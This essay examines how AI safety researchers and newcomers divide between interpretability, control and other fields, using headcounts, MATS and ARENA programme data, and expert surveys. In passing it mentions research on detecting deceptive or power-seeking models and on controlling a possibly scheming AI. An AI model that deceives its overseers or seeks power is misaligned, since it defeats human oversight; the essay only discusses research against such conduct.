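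The same paper can also appear under several agendas, so these figures count listings rather than distinct papers. *Caught in the Act*, by Gerard Boxo and colleagues, is about detecting deception and appears twice within interpretability alone. The list has also contained mistakes. A reader from AE Studio found three titles in the company's entry that didn't exist and suspected that a language model had made them up. The links went to real papers, so the number of outputs was still right, and the current version has the correct titles.

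### Papers per person

Paper counts are a poor substitute for researcher counts because the amount of work behind a paper varies too much. Arb Research guesses that 50 to 100 FTEs work on sparse coding, which had 44 outputs, and that 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering, which had 33. That comes to between one and two and a half FTEs per output in sparse coding, and between three and six in reverse engineering. If the ratio differs this much between two neighbouring parts of interpretability, it probably can't be used to compare interpretability with governance or control.

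Judging by these guesses, though, McAleese probably undercounted interpretability researchers. The range for reverse engineering alone includes 122, his total for all of interpretability. Adding sparse coding gives 150 to 300, which counts some people twice but leaves out the rest of the field.

McAleese may have undercounted safety researchers outside interpretability by at least as much. Arb Research counts more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" working on what it calls iterative alignment, in which company teams adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. McAleese lists only 15 FTEs for OpenAI and 5 for Meta, so he must have left most of these people out. Adding 500 of them to his total would cut interpretability's share from 19% to 11%. Whether they belong in the total is partly a matter of judgment, since making a chatbot follow instructions is both safety work and ordinary product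 development.

### What a share can be used for

Even counted generously, interpretability makes up about a quarter of the staff or papers listed above. This rules out some of the stronger versions of the complaint, such as the claim that most technical AI safety researchers work on interpretability. It still seems to be one of the largest specialities, and far larger than control.

Whether a quarter is too much depends on how much one more researcher would add in each field. If returns are logarithmic, the next average researcher adds k/n, where k stands for the field's importance and solvability and n is its number of researchers. McAleese counts 122 researchers in interpretability and 11 in control. If k were the same for both, one more person would add 11 times as much in control. But his count for control leaves out researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute.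 If there were 40 of them (an invented figure), control would have 51 researchers, and one more would add 2.4 times as much there as in interpretability.

A better headcount could settle how many people work in each field, but not how important interpretability is relative to control. With 122 people in interpretability and 51 in control, someone who thinks interpretability is five times as important as control would send the next person to interpretability, while someone who thinks the two are equally important would send them to control.

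## What newcomers choose in training programmes

Lists of organisations and papers leave out most newcomers, but training programmes keep records of them. In August 2023, Segerie cited four programmes in arguing that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. He reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA that June were on interpretability. MATS has since published more detailed figures. In its 2023 and early 2024 rounds, interpretability's share of the work ranged from a fifth to a half, depending on the round and on what MATS counted. The figures for 2025 and 2026 give the number of participants, but not enough detail to calculate interpretability's share.

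### Segerie's four examples

ARENA's figure is 88%, far above any plausible estimate of interpretability's share of working researchers. The organiser of that round objected to Segerie's use of the figure in a comment under the post. The organiser wrote that ARENA's final projects are meant to give participants engineering skills and experience of working in a group, not to turn them into safety researchers, and that the original idea hadn't been to push people towards safety topics. Redwood Research had done something similar at its second bootcamp, where, as far as the organiser could remember, every suggested project was either on interpretability or unrelated to safety.

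The organiser explained the 14 projects by saying that participants had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting interpretability work, and that such a project seemed a good way to practise engineering and get a feel for safety research at the same time. When ARENA asked participants how their views on AI safety had changed, some thought better of interpretability than before and some thought worse. Their opinion of technical safety research as a whole had improved more consistently.

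This is a good reason not to treat the 88% as a forecast of anyone's career. It is weaker evidence that the balance was right, because participants who meet mostly interpretability researchers have little chance to discover that they would prefer control or evaluations. The organiser later joined Nanda's interpretability stream at MATS.

Anyone can enter Apart Research's hackathons, so attendance there is closer to what newcomers would choose if they didn't need a mentor to accept them. Segerie, citing Esben Kran of Apart, wrote that interpretability hackathons tended to draw 3.12 times as many participants as the other technical ones. (He left out the governance hackathon.) This ratio compares attendance per event, so interpretability's share of all participants depends on how many events of each kind there were. If a quarter of the technical hackathons were on interpretability, they drew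 3.12/(3.12 + 3), or 51%, of the participants. If a tenth were, they drew 26%. Either way, the ratio suggests that interpretability was popular, though a weekend is a small commitment and attendance also depends on factors such as date and publicity.

Segerie wrote, from impression rather than a count, that the students at ML4Good's last three bootcamps had all started out interested in interpretability, which he called a "very powerful attractor". He admitted he was partly responsible. He used interpretability in his own classes, had ten hours of teaching material on it, and thought he had steered "too many people" into it.

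His remaining example was MATS, where he said interpretability streams were among the most competitive. He said people tried hard to get in, failed and lost motivation, which he considered an important new problem. This competition shows that many people want to do interpretability, but it doesn't show that many end up doing it.

While Segerie was writing, most MATS fellows were working on topics other than mechanistic interpretability. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, which covers the round that ended that September, reports that about a fifth of the final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and a third involved evaluations or demonstrations. Within a few months of each other, two well-known programmes had mechanistic interpretability shares of about 20% and 88%. Much of the difference probably comes from who chose the topics.

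### At MATS, the mentors come first

ARENA's participants gravitated towards interpretability after they had arrived. MATS settles much of a cohort's mix before anyone applies. In 2023 and early 2024 the process went roughly like this:

1. Researchers who wanted to be mentors filled in a form, and MATS's leadership chose among them. The leadership considered how much each research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, how experienced the researcher was, and how supporting that person would affect the wider field.
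2. MATS worked out how many fellows it could afford and divided the places among the mentors, going by where one more fellow would add the most value. An experienced mentor might get four places before a new one got any.
3. People applied to particular mentors, who set their own entrance tests and picked the fellows they wanted.

As long as every mentor finds enough good applicants, interpretability's share of MATS fellows depends on how the programme divides its places, not on how keen applicants are to work on interpretability.

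In its winter 2023–24 round, MATS took 63 fellows from 429 applicants (15%). The fellows presented their research over two days at the end, and interpretability talks filled the first day. Interpretability featured in 52% of the presentations. MATS also gave a figure of 37% for mechanistic interpretability alone, and later said that 44% of the fellows' research had been on interpretability, compared with 18% on evaluations and demonstrations and 17% on oversight and control. The three interpretability figures probably differ because they use different definitions. For example, a talk can feature interpretability when its main subject is something else, and not all interpretability is mechanistic.

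Under the narrower definition, the share rose from about 20% to 37% in half a year. The number of applicants hardly changed from the summer's 461, but only 6 of the summer's 15 mentors were among the 23 in the winter round. The six included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who both work on interpretability. The change in mentors may well explain most of the increase. It is hard to be sure, because one figure counts projects and the other counts talks, and the applicants' interests could have changed too.

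A single mentor can have a large effect on interpretability's share of a cohort. Nanda had 10 fellows that winter, which was 16% of the cohort and far more than most mentors had. If all of them worked on interpretability, they were more than a third of the roughly 28 fellows in the field, and without them its share of the cohort would have been about a third instead of 44%.

Applicants still have some influence. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the mentor's standards, and some fellows changed streams to work with someone who suited them better. About a quarter of that summer's fellows said they had complete control over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between. But even fellows with complete control had already chosen a mentor with particular interests, so few of these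 projects were a free choice among all the fields of AI safety.

### Whether applicants wanted interpretability most

A mentor's acceptance rate depends on the number of places as well as the number of applicants, so it doesn't reliably show what applicants wanted. A mentor who takes 10 of 380 applicants has the same acceptance rate as one who takes 1 of 38, despite attracting ten times as many applicants. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor, but the range alone doesn't show which mentors worked on interpretability.

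The entrance tests make the rates even harder to interpret. Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, trying to make progress on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Someone with a passing interest in the field wouldn't do that. A mentor with an easier test could attract more applications from less keen people, and so have a lower acceptance rate.

Nanda's training phase, a month of remote teaching and research before the main programme, provides more direct evidence of demand. He accepted 30 people, knowing that only some would go further, and 10 did. Another 14 attended as auditors with no chance of a place in the main programme, so they could expect to gain only the training itself.

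MATS also collected the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds, and interpretability was the most popular subject with both groups. So MATS didn't force the large number of interpretability places on applicants who would rather have done something else. Since both groups favoured interpretability, the mix of fellows can't be used to separate the influence of applicants from that of mentors.

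Conclusions drawn from one cohort need caution because the share of places MATS gives to interpretability may differ from the share of applicants who want to do it. To use invented figures, if 60% of applicants want to do interpretability but MATS gives it 35% of the places, someone who looks only at the fellows will conclude that it attracts about a third of newcomers. If the percentages are reversed and there are enough good applicants to fill the places, the same person will overestimate interest in the field. A record of applicants' first choices would therefore be more useful than a list of finished projects.

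### The record since 2024

MATS has grown a great deal, and the information about interpretability has become thinner:

| MATS round | Fellows | Mentors | Applicants | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 | A fifth of final projects (mechanistic only) |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 429 | 44% of research |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 40 | — | 35% of research (planned) |
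| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | — | Unknown |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | About 2,200 | Unknown |

MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share of fellows' research to 35% for summer 2024. Evaluations and demonstrations would stay at about 17%, while oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. One of that summer's mentors counted 11 of the 39 mentors (28%) as working on interpretability in a narrow sense. By the same mentor's count, the share had fallen modestly from about 8 of 23 (35%) in the previous round.

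The number of newcomers in interpretability may have risen slightly even as their share fell. If MATS carried out its plan, interpretability went from 44% of 63 fellows, or about 28 people, to 35% of 90, or about 32. Oversight and control went from about 11 fellows to about 24. This would reassure someone who worries about the balance between fields much more than someone who worries that interpretability has too many people.

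What happened in practice is less clear. MATS describes the summer 2024 round as covering mechanistic interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight and governance, with at least four governance mentors. It lists at least five interpretability papers from the round, three of them about sparse autoencoders, as well as work on jailbreaks, control and the evaluation of AI agents. However, the list doesn't show how many fellows worked in each area, because several fellows may share a paper and others may finish the programme without one.

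MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that the programme supported 98 fellows with 57 mentors that summer, and that 115 people had applied to be mentors. By then the programme had five broad tracks. MATS (2026), an analysis of how it selected fellows for summer 2026, lists them as empirical research, policy and strategy, technical governance, theory, and compute infrastructure. The empirical track covers interpretability along with control, oversight and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so the number of people in it can't be used as a count of people in interpretability.

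The selection analysis shows that MATS has become much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026 and MATS made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5%. Compared with winter 2023–24, there were five times as many applicants for about twice as many places. Segerie's worry about disappointed applicants now applies to the whole programme, whether or not interpretability is a special case.

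Interpretability mentors also look for different people. MATS compared the applicants whom different kinds of streams ranked highly and found that interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. These differences affect how easily a newcomer could move between fields. For example, an applicant who is strong in mathematics but a mediocre programmer would probably have better prospects in interpretability.

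I'm wary of reading too much into this, because what mentors look for isn't necessarily what makes a fellow successful. In three recent rounds, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Someone who fits the usual profile for interpretability might do just as well in control if a control mentor took them on. The comparison of streams also leaves out Nanda, who runs his own selection process in parallel.

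Other programmes don't fill the gap. SPAR, which matches mentees with research projects, listed 137 projects for its spring 2026 round and tagged them by topic, including mechanistic interpretability. But a project can have several tags. For example, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at the University of California, Berkeley, offered a project on finding signs of deception and power-seeking inside a model and stopping a harmful action before the model takes it. The project is tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Shares based on these tags would add up to more than 100%, and they would describe the projects on offer, not how many mentees chose each one.

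It is also unclear how recent projects at ARENA and LASR Labs divide between fields. The most recent figures that allow a comparison between fields are therefore those for MATS in 2024. They are too old to show what newcomers are choosing in late 2026, particularly as MATS now takes about twice as many fellows as it did then.

### From a first project to a job

A first project in interpretability adds to crowding in the long run only if the person stays in the field. For the winter 2026 round of his MATS stream, Nanda planned to take about 32 people into a five-week online exploration phase and about 8 of those into the 12-week research phase, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*. A count of first projects in interpretability would include all 32, about four times the number who become MATS fellows.

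The other 24 don't necessarily leave AI safety. In the summer 2025 round, five people who had done only the exploration phase found other MATS mentors as a result, according to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29*, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers about their short projects. Some of the five may have stayed in interpretability under another mentor. An earlier participant, Jay Bailey, didn't reach the in-person phase in winter 2022–23, but said the month of training had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue interpretability long term.

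The eventual size of interpretability depends heavily on how many newcomers stay in it. McAleese counted 122 people in interpretability out of 629 in technical safety, or 19%. Suppose that 100 newcomers join, that 44 of them did a first project in interpretability, and that nobody else joins or leaves. If all 44 stay in interpretability, it will have 166 people out of 729, or 23%. If half of them move to other safety fields, it will have 144, or 20%. Interpretability's share of the workforce could therefore barely increase even if it were by far the most common first project for a year or two.

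Telling which of these is closer to the truth would require following people from their first project to their later jobs and recording their research area each time. The surveys of former MATS fellows mostly record the type of work or employer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) covers 72 people from the first four rounds, 46% of everyone who had taken part. Of these, 49% were working or interning on "AI alignment/control" and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The categories don't separate interpretability from other research areas.

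Of those who replied, 78% were still doing some kind of alignment research. That is encouraging for MATS, but people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, the true figure would be about 36%.

MATS also followed up the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which interpretability had a large share. Thirty-six of its fellows continued their research in a four-month extension, and 18 of them answered questions about their careers roughly five months after it ended. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, and three (17%) had no job. Many had hoped to join one of the leading AI companies, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. These fellows evidently had to fit their plans to the jobs available, and some may have changed research area as a result.

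*Where do MATS alumni go?* covers more recent rounds. Between 50% and 80% of respondents, or slightly more in some rounds, said they worked at an AI safety organisation, though MATS warns that more engaged alumni tend to reply. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills such as running careful experiments could be useful in several fields, but a reference from an interpretability mentor is probably most useful with an employer who knows the mentor's work, which would encourage people to stay in the field where they started.

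Former trainees have gone on to work both inside and outside interpretability. Cody Rushing moved from Nanda's stream into control, while MATS credits a former fellow with co-founding Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Two cases can't show which path is more common.

Surveys of alumni also leave out the people MATS turned down, who were Segerie's concern. For summer 2026, about 2,000 applicants got neither an offer nor a place on the waiting list. Some people reapply, and MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly because they were more likely to get through the early stages. The rest may have entered another safety field, gone back to ordinary software jobs or, as Segerie feared, given up.

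## Why newcomers choose interpretability

Most explanations of interpretability's popularity come from people who teach it, supervise research in it or criticise it. They largely agree that it is fascinating and easy to start. They disagree about whether newcomers also choose it for lack of a good case for anything else, and about whether AI companies' commercial interests play a part. Nearly all the evidence consists of people's memories of their own choices and their impressions of other people's.

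### A beautiful problem with a good story

Nanda, who calls the field a "nerd snipe", was drawn in by it himself. He told 80,000 Hours that he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable, which depressed him. Then he came across work by Chris Olah, later his boss at Anthropic, who had found neurons in image models that responded to curves, or to anything to do with Donald Trump. In his own project, Nanda studied a model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He worked out from its weights that it had learned an "unexpectedly beautiful" method based on Fourier transforms.

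This kind of discovery appeals to mathematicians. Nanda, who trained as one, says many others in the field share his taste for complex, elegant ideas. Segerie says he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wondered how to reuse it, and went into interpretability "without asking too many questions".

Wiblin asked whether AI control and scalable oversight were just as exciting. Nanda replied that most AI safety researchers are bad at marketing, whereas he and several other interpretability researchers are good at it. He said control researchers could present their work as a battle of wits with a schemer that might be smarter than any human. He thought Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research had done this better than anyone before him when he was interviewed on the podcast. If Nanda is right, some of interpretability's appeal comes from how people present it, and other fields could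 copy that.

Interpretability is also easy to explain to outsiders: nobody knows how these systems work, and scientists are opening them up to find out. Segerie, who rejects nearly every argument that interpretability will reduce the risks from AI, accepts that it is useful for outreach. He quotes Raymond D's opinion that no other alignment approach comes close to giving people as good a non-technical story about the problem and how researchers can make progress on it.

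However, readers often miss the caveats. Nanda reckons that 95% of people never read past the first post in a Twitter thread. His example is Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that researchers altered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Many people have told him how exciting it was, but very few have asked whether a written instruction to the model would have had the same effect (he thinks not quite). Researchers in a young field also favour projects where they expect to make progress, so an outsider who sees a run of successes can easily conclude that the whole problem is under control. Some newcomers may therefore be choosing interpretability because they overestimate its progress.

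### An easy place to start

Nanda rates interpretability's teaching materials above those of newer fields. He recommends Callum McDougall's coding tutorials for ARENA, Javier Ferrando's primer on the main techniques, and a few literature reviews. He calls interpretability "a very shallow field", meaning that a beginner needs to learn few concepts before engaging with the latest papers. The mathematics is mostly linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and optimisation. He advises beginners to do many tiny projects and not to worry about dropping one after two weeks, since the point is to learn. These projects also need little computing power and give quick feedback.

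All of this makes interpretability an obvious choice for someone who has no supervisor and no money for computing. But good tutorials can be a result of popularity as well as a cause, because a field with more people has more potential teachers and more readers for them to write for. Nanda produced some of the materials himself, so he knows them well but isn't a neutral judge of them. He also says the differences between fields could change quite quickly.

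Interpretability's low computing costs could explain why a beginner prefers it to research that involves training large models. They are a much weaker explanation for preferring it to governance, which usually needs no computing power, or to simple evaluations that consist of prompting a model and reading its answers.

Newcomers' own accounts rarely appear in this debate. One exception is *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a blog post by someone trying to work out how to contribute to interpretability. The writer describes the field as young, accessible and full of opportunities, and is most drawn to the question of whether people can trust a model's chain of thought. Both importance and ease mattered in this choice: the work has a clear connection to making AI safer, it is urgent because future models may stop reasoning in English, and researchers can test their ideas with concrete tasks on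 today's models.

The same post calls interpretability "arguably one of the most crucial and neglected parts of AI safety". This is odd, because the writer draws heavily on Nanda, whose remark was about neglect by machine learning researchers. But a reader could easily take that remark to be about AI safety as well. At least one newcomer has entered the field believing that it is short of people.

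### The people and arguments that newcomers meet

If ARENA's organiser was right that participants picked up their interest partly from the interpretability researchers around them, the field's early lead will tend to persist even if the original reasons for it have gone. Former trainees become the next group's teachers and mentors.

Reputation may also draw newcomers to interpretability. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described mechanistic interpretability as probably the most broadly respected direction in the field. A newcomer who can't yet judge research agendas might reasonably go by what experienced people respect.

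Not everyone in AI shares that respect. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that researchers in the field are used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Newcomers who enter through AI safety courses may therefore hear a much higher opinion of interpretability than they would in an ordinary machine learning department.

Ngo puts more weight on people's judgment. In a comment under Segerie's post, he wrote that so many people work on interpretability mainly because they don't see equally promising alternatives. He thought the best way to rebalance the field would be to explain clearly why other directions are worth working on. When Segerie pointed out that he had listed plenty of them in his post, Ngo replied that he hadn't really argued that they were valuable. Segerie accepted this about governance and coordination, and said he hoped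 to make that case in a later post.

Ngo and Nanda would both like researchers in other fields to explain their work better. But if Ngo is right that people have compared the options, interpretability's popularity is stronger evidence of its value than if people simply find it absorbing. Both explanations are probably partly true, even for the same person. Someone who loves taking models apart has little reason to look for the best argument for governance.

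### Whether AI companies' interests explain it

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short post by the pseudonymous writer plex, offers a more cynical explanation. The space race took up 4.4% of the United States federal budget at its peak, which surprised plex until a friend remarked that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. Plex sees a similar pattern in interpretability, where researchers believe they are doing pure safety work, while AI companies want the results because they show where a model is inefficient and how to improve it. The post's main example is Hyena, a proposed faster design for language models, whose developers used interpretability benchmarks to guide their work. The post adds that many training programmes prepare people for well-paid, prestigious jobs.

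One commenter thought that this kind of incentive explained only a small part of interpretability's popularity. As far as the commenter knew, nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major advance in AI capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. AI companies also find it much less appealing than training models on human feedback. The commenter's simpler explanation was that people in interpretability can define a project clearly, make progress and get quick feedback, whereas most of the alignment research that could help with far more advanced AI is "utterly soul grinding".

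Another commenter had talked to a fair number of people who joined the field to work on interpretability. They found it easier to understand than most safety research, with cleaner projects, and it seemed less weird to academics. In reply, plex said this was a large part of what was going on and could easily be the main cause. In a later review of the post, plex mostly stood by the post's main claim, summarising it as "interpretability won't be enough to save the world and could boost AI capabilities". Those concerns, even if true, don't explain why newcomers choose interpretability.

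Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was confident that a non-trivial fraction of young alignment researchers choose interpretability partly because it also qualifies them for ordinary machine learning jobs, which pay extremely well. A sceptic of plex's theory found this plausible, but said it was very different from claiming that companies fund the research because it is profitable. Someone else wondered whether people are instead drawn to interpretability because they already like machine learning engineering.

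Companies could also affect newcomers indirectly, through the supply of mentors. Habryka argued that Google DeepMind would be less happy to let its staff mentor outsiders if other machine learning researchers didn't respect the resulting work. The sceptic doubted that the company supported Nanda's MATS stream to recruit people for capabilities work. Neither offered data. But the choice of mentors largely determines what MATS fellows work on, so a company that let its interpretability researchers mentor more readily than its other researchers would bring more newcomers into interpretability, even if none of them had considered the company's profits.

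### Searching where the light is

John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists of acting like the drunk in the joke who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks the field rewards people for tackling easy problems rather than the ones on which humanity's survival might plausibly depend.

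The objection came up in a discussion under *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, where a commenter, BT, wanted everyone entering the field to know that research on current AI systems has more funding, more people and better feedback than theoretical work, but is "inevitably streetlighting". BT argued that today's language models aren't minds, and that interpretability researchers mostly search them for things people already understand. In BT's view, a much more advanced AI might think with concepts that no human has, and a method that recognises only familiar concepts would miss them.

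Another commenter, Bloom, partly agreed. He wrote that so many different people now work in the more accessible areas that many don't understand the alignment problem well enough to notice when they are searching in the wrong place. But he thought some interpretability research, such as ontology identification, could get closer to the hard parts of the problem. Ontology identification tries to work out how a model's concepts correspond to human ones. BT answered that this research, as done in practice, is "pretty useless".

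A third participant argued that interpretability was at least heading towards the problems BT cared about, though it had not yet made clear progress on them. BT replied that putting off the hard problems is exactly what streetlighting looks like. A fourth, sname, thought researchers could sometimes build a new streetlight by finding a way to run experiments on a question that had been out of reach.

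In at least one case, interpretability has gone beyond ideas that people already had. Nanda told 80,000 Hours about a study in which Lisa Schut, Been Kim and their colleagues extracted a concept from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program. They found positions that the program could solve and grandmasters couldn't, and used them to teach the grandmasters the concept behind the solutions. Afterwards, the grandmasters felt they had learned something new. But Nanda knows of no other example of researchers extracting superhuman knowledge, and says that this one was "a big pain" and that chess is probably an easy case.

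Few people dispute that the streetlight effect explains why newcomers choose interpretability. The commenter who defended interpretability against plex also said that quick feedback draws people in, and often argues that the field is looking for solutions in the wrong place. People disagree about whether interpretability might provide those solutions anyway.

Even if BT is right, that doesn't mean newcomers should move from interpretability to control or evaluations, since those fields also study current models. BT would rather fund talented newcomers to work independently on the core difficulties of alignment, even if that takes resources from existing research. In a related discussion, one participant considered 90% of interpretability "crap" but still thought it was much closer than most alignment research to a field that isn't searching under the streetlight. Someone with that view could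 worry a lot about streetlighting and still send newcomers to interpretability.

### Recruiting people who then move on

Segerie compares interpretability to a honeypot. He says it is very good at attracting technical people to AI safety, but that most of them would then probably be better off working on something else, unless interpretability is their strong comparative advantage.

Nanda partly agrees. He told 80,000 Hours that the field's appeal has brought in lots of people who wouldn't otherwise be doing safety work, possibly including him, but that a bias towards one field also leads to a poor allocation of people. He also thinks someone struggling to get into any safety field might benefit from learning some interpretability, because the technical skills carry over.

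Some interpretability skills carry over to other work better than others. *The Field at a Glance* lists five strengths that Nanda attributes to interpretability researchers. Designing experiments that could disprove a vague hypothesis would be useful in almost any empirical field, as would investigating one strange behaviour in depth. Using sparse autoencoders to find what drives a behaviour, or to generate hypotheses nobody had thought of, is more specialised. Experience with a model's internals is valuable to a control team that monitors models with probes, but of little use in drafting a safety standard.

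The benefit of a honeypot also depends on where the recruits would have gone without it. Suppose, with the same invented figures as before, that a newcomer adds 1 unit of value in interpretability and 4 in scalable oversight, and that interpretability's appeal brings in ten people. If all ten stay, they add 10 units, but each one who would otherwise have gone into oversight would have added 4 there. The appeal does good overall if no more than two of them would have gone into oversight. If five of the ten later move to oversight, the total rises to 25 units, and the appeal does good overall even if six would have gone there anyway.

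So the honeypot works best if it attracts people from outside AI safety and lets them leave interpretability. Both conditions are doubtful for people already on an AI safety course, many of whom would otherwise have chosen another safety field. The second may also fail for people who like interpretability too much to move, or whose only reference comes from an interpretability mentor. If Habryka is right about job prospects, some of those who do leave will take ordinary machine learning jobs instead of doing other safety work.

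### How to tell the causes apart

The proposed causes overlap so much that personal stories can't separate them. Someone who found a good tutorial, enjoyed it and then met an inspiring mentor may not know which of these made the difference. Training programmes could find out more by changing one thing at a time and recording what people want to work on before and after:

| Proposed cause | What a programme could try | Expected result if the cause is important |
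|---|---|---|
| Better tutorials | Write equally good exercises for control or scalable oversight | More people choose projects in that field |
| Little computing power needed | Give beginners free computing time | More people choose projects that involve training models |
| Contact with interpretability researchers | Vary which researchers teach each group | Projects follow the teachers' fields |
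| No clear case for the alternatives | Ask applicants to read a strong argument for each field | Interpretability falls in their rankings |
| Job prospects | Compare applicants who already have a secure machine learning job with those who don't | Those without one favour interpretability more |

The last of these only compares two groups, which could differ in other ways. The programme could run the others as proper experiments by assigning people to groups at random. If interpretability stayed just as popular in all of them, Nanda's explanation that the subject itself is absorbing would look much stronger.

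MATS could start by asking the fellows in its large shared stream to rank the fields on arrival and again after their week of trying out projects. Comparing the two rankings would show how much exposure to other work changes their minds.

ARENA could teach interpretability first to half of a round and control first to the other half. But with about 15 people in each half, the result would probably be inconclusive. If nine people in one half and five in the other chose interpretability projects, a gap at least that large would occur about 27% of the time even if the order of teaching made no difference. ARENA would need to combine several rounds, or run the same trial with other courses that use its curriculum.

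## What surveys of researchers and employers say

Four studies from 2023 to 2025 asked which AI safety work was most promising, what $10 million would achieve, or what kinds of people employers wanted. None asked experts directly where the next researcher would do the most good. The answers are more favorable to interpretability research that tests and applies its methods than to the basic study of features and circuits. They also suggest that the field has too few people who can supervise newcomers, whatever the newcomers work on.

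### What 17 experts were excited about

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) summarises 17 interviews that McLean held between March 2023 and February 2024. He looked for senior people with a range of opinions and backgrounds, but says he also favoured those who were easy to reach. All the interviewees took at least somewhat seriously the idea that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential safety organisation, was available.

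McLean asked which research direction or other activity would most reduce existential risk, and how. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six votes, though two people were counted against it. Governance got four votes, as did black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour without looking inside it. These are minimum figures, because the interviews were loosely structured and not every topic came up in each.

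The six votes don't mean that six people wanted more interpretability researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was talking about the value of the whole field. He found it hard to imagine success without interpretability because he thinks nothing else can rule out that a model is deceiving people. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt both wanted more work on black-box evaluations relative to interpretability. Cotra thought evaluations could get "up to 85%" of what is needed. She said people hope interpretability could reach 100% after some breakthroughs, but she doubted there was time.

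McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. The main themes he reports don't include having too many people in interpretability. Three respondents thought the movement had underestimated public outreach and policy. One of them, Holly Elmore, suspected people of convincing themselves that the work they found fun was also the best way to save the world. Her complaint was about technical research in general, but it is much the same as Nanda's about nerd-sniping.

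### Ratings of individual research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about much narrower topics. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they divided technical research into 105 areas and invited the lead authors of example papers from each, plus others whom they found through literature searches and recommendations. Of the 515 people they invited, 53 (about 10%) replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

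- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The top places went mostly to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The table shows the interpretability areas alongside some of their competitors:

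| Research area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| **Mechanistic understanding of reasoning in language models** | 12 | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3 |
| **Validating and applying interpretability methods** | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 8 |
| Control of untrusted models | 15 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 22 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
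| **Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret** | 27 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Debate (a scalable oversight method) | 32 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| **Eliciting knowledge that a model has but doesn't state** | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| **How a model's internals develop during training** | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 8 |
| **Interpretability foundations** | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 8 |
| **Feature and circuit analysis** | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |

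The interpretability areas, in bold, are spread across most of the ranking. A newcomer could therefore make a bigger mistake by choosing the wrong area of interpretability than by choosing interpretability over control. Respondents preferred testing whether interpretability methods work and applying them, which is close to what pragmatic interpretability researchers advocate. Feature and circuit analysis, which is closer to the ambitious project of reverse-engineering models, ranked 60th.

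Respondents disagreed sharply about the importance of that low-ranked area. Only two sets of seven ratings fit the average and variance that O'Brien and colleagues report for it: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Four or five people therefore agreed that the work was important, and the other two or three disagreed. The area would have ranked 52nd without one of its lowest ratings and 63rd without one of its highest. By contrast, validating and applying interpretability methods was among the five areas on which respondents agreed most.

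Scalable oversight, often suggested as an alternative for interpretability newcomers, did no better. Its five areas ranked between 32nd and 69th, with an average promise score of 11.8 out of 25, compared with 13.2 for the five interpretability areas on understanding model internals. The second average leaves out two broader areas in the survey's interpretability category, transparency and explainability. Someone who trusts these ratings would steer newcomers toward evaluations or AI agent monitoring before debate.

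The tractability statement is the closest any of the four studies came to asking about marginal value, because it concerns additional money. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure), $10 million pays for 20 people for two years. That would add 10% to 20% to the 100 to 200 full-time equivalents that Arb Research guesses work on reverse engineering, but would nearly triple the 11 that McAleese counts in control. One would expect respondents to think the money would do less in a crowded area, and they did give feature and circuit analysis a near-neutral 3.17, against 4.25 for control.

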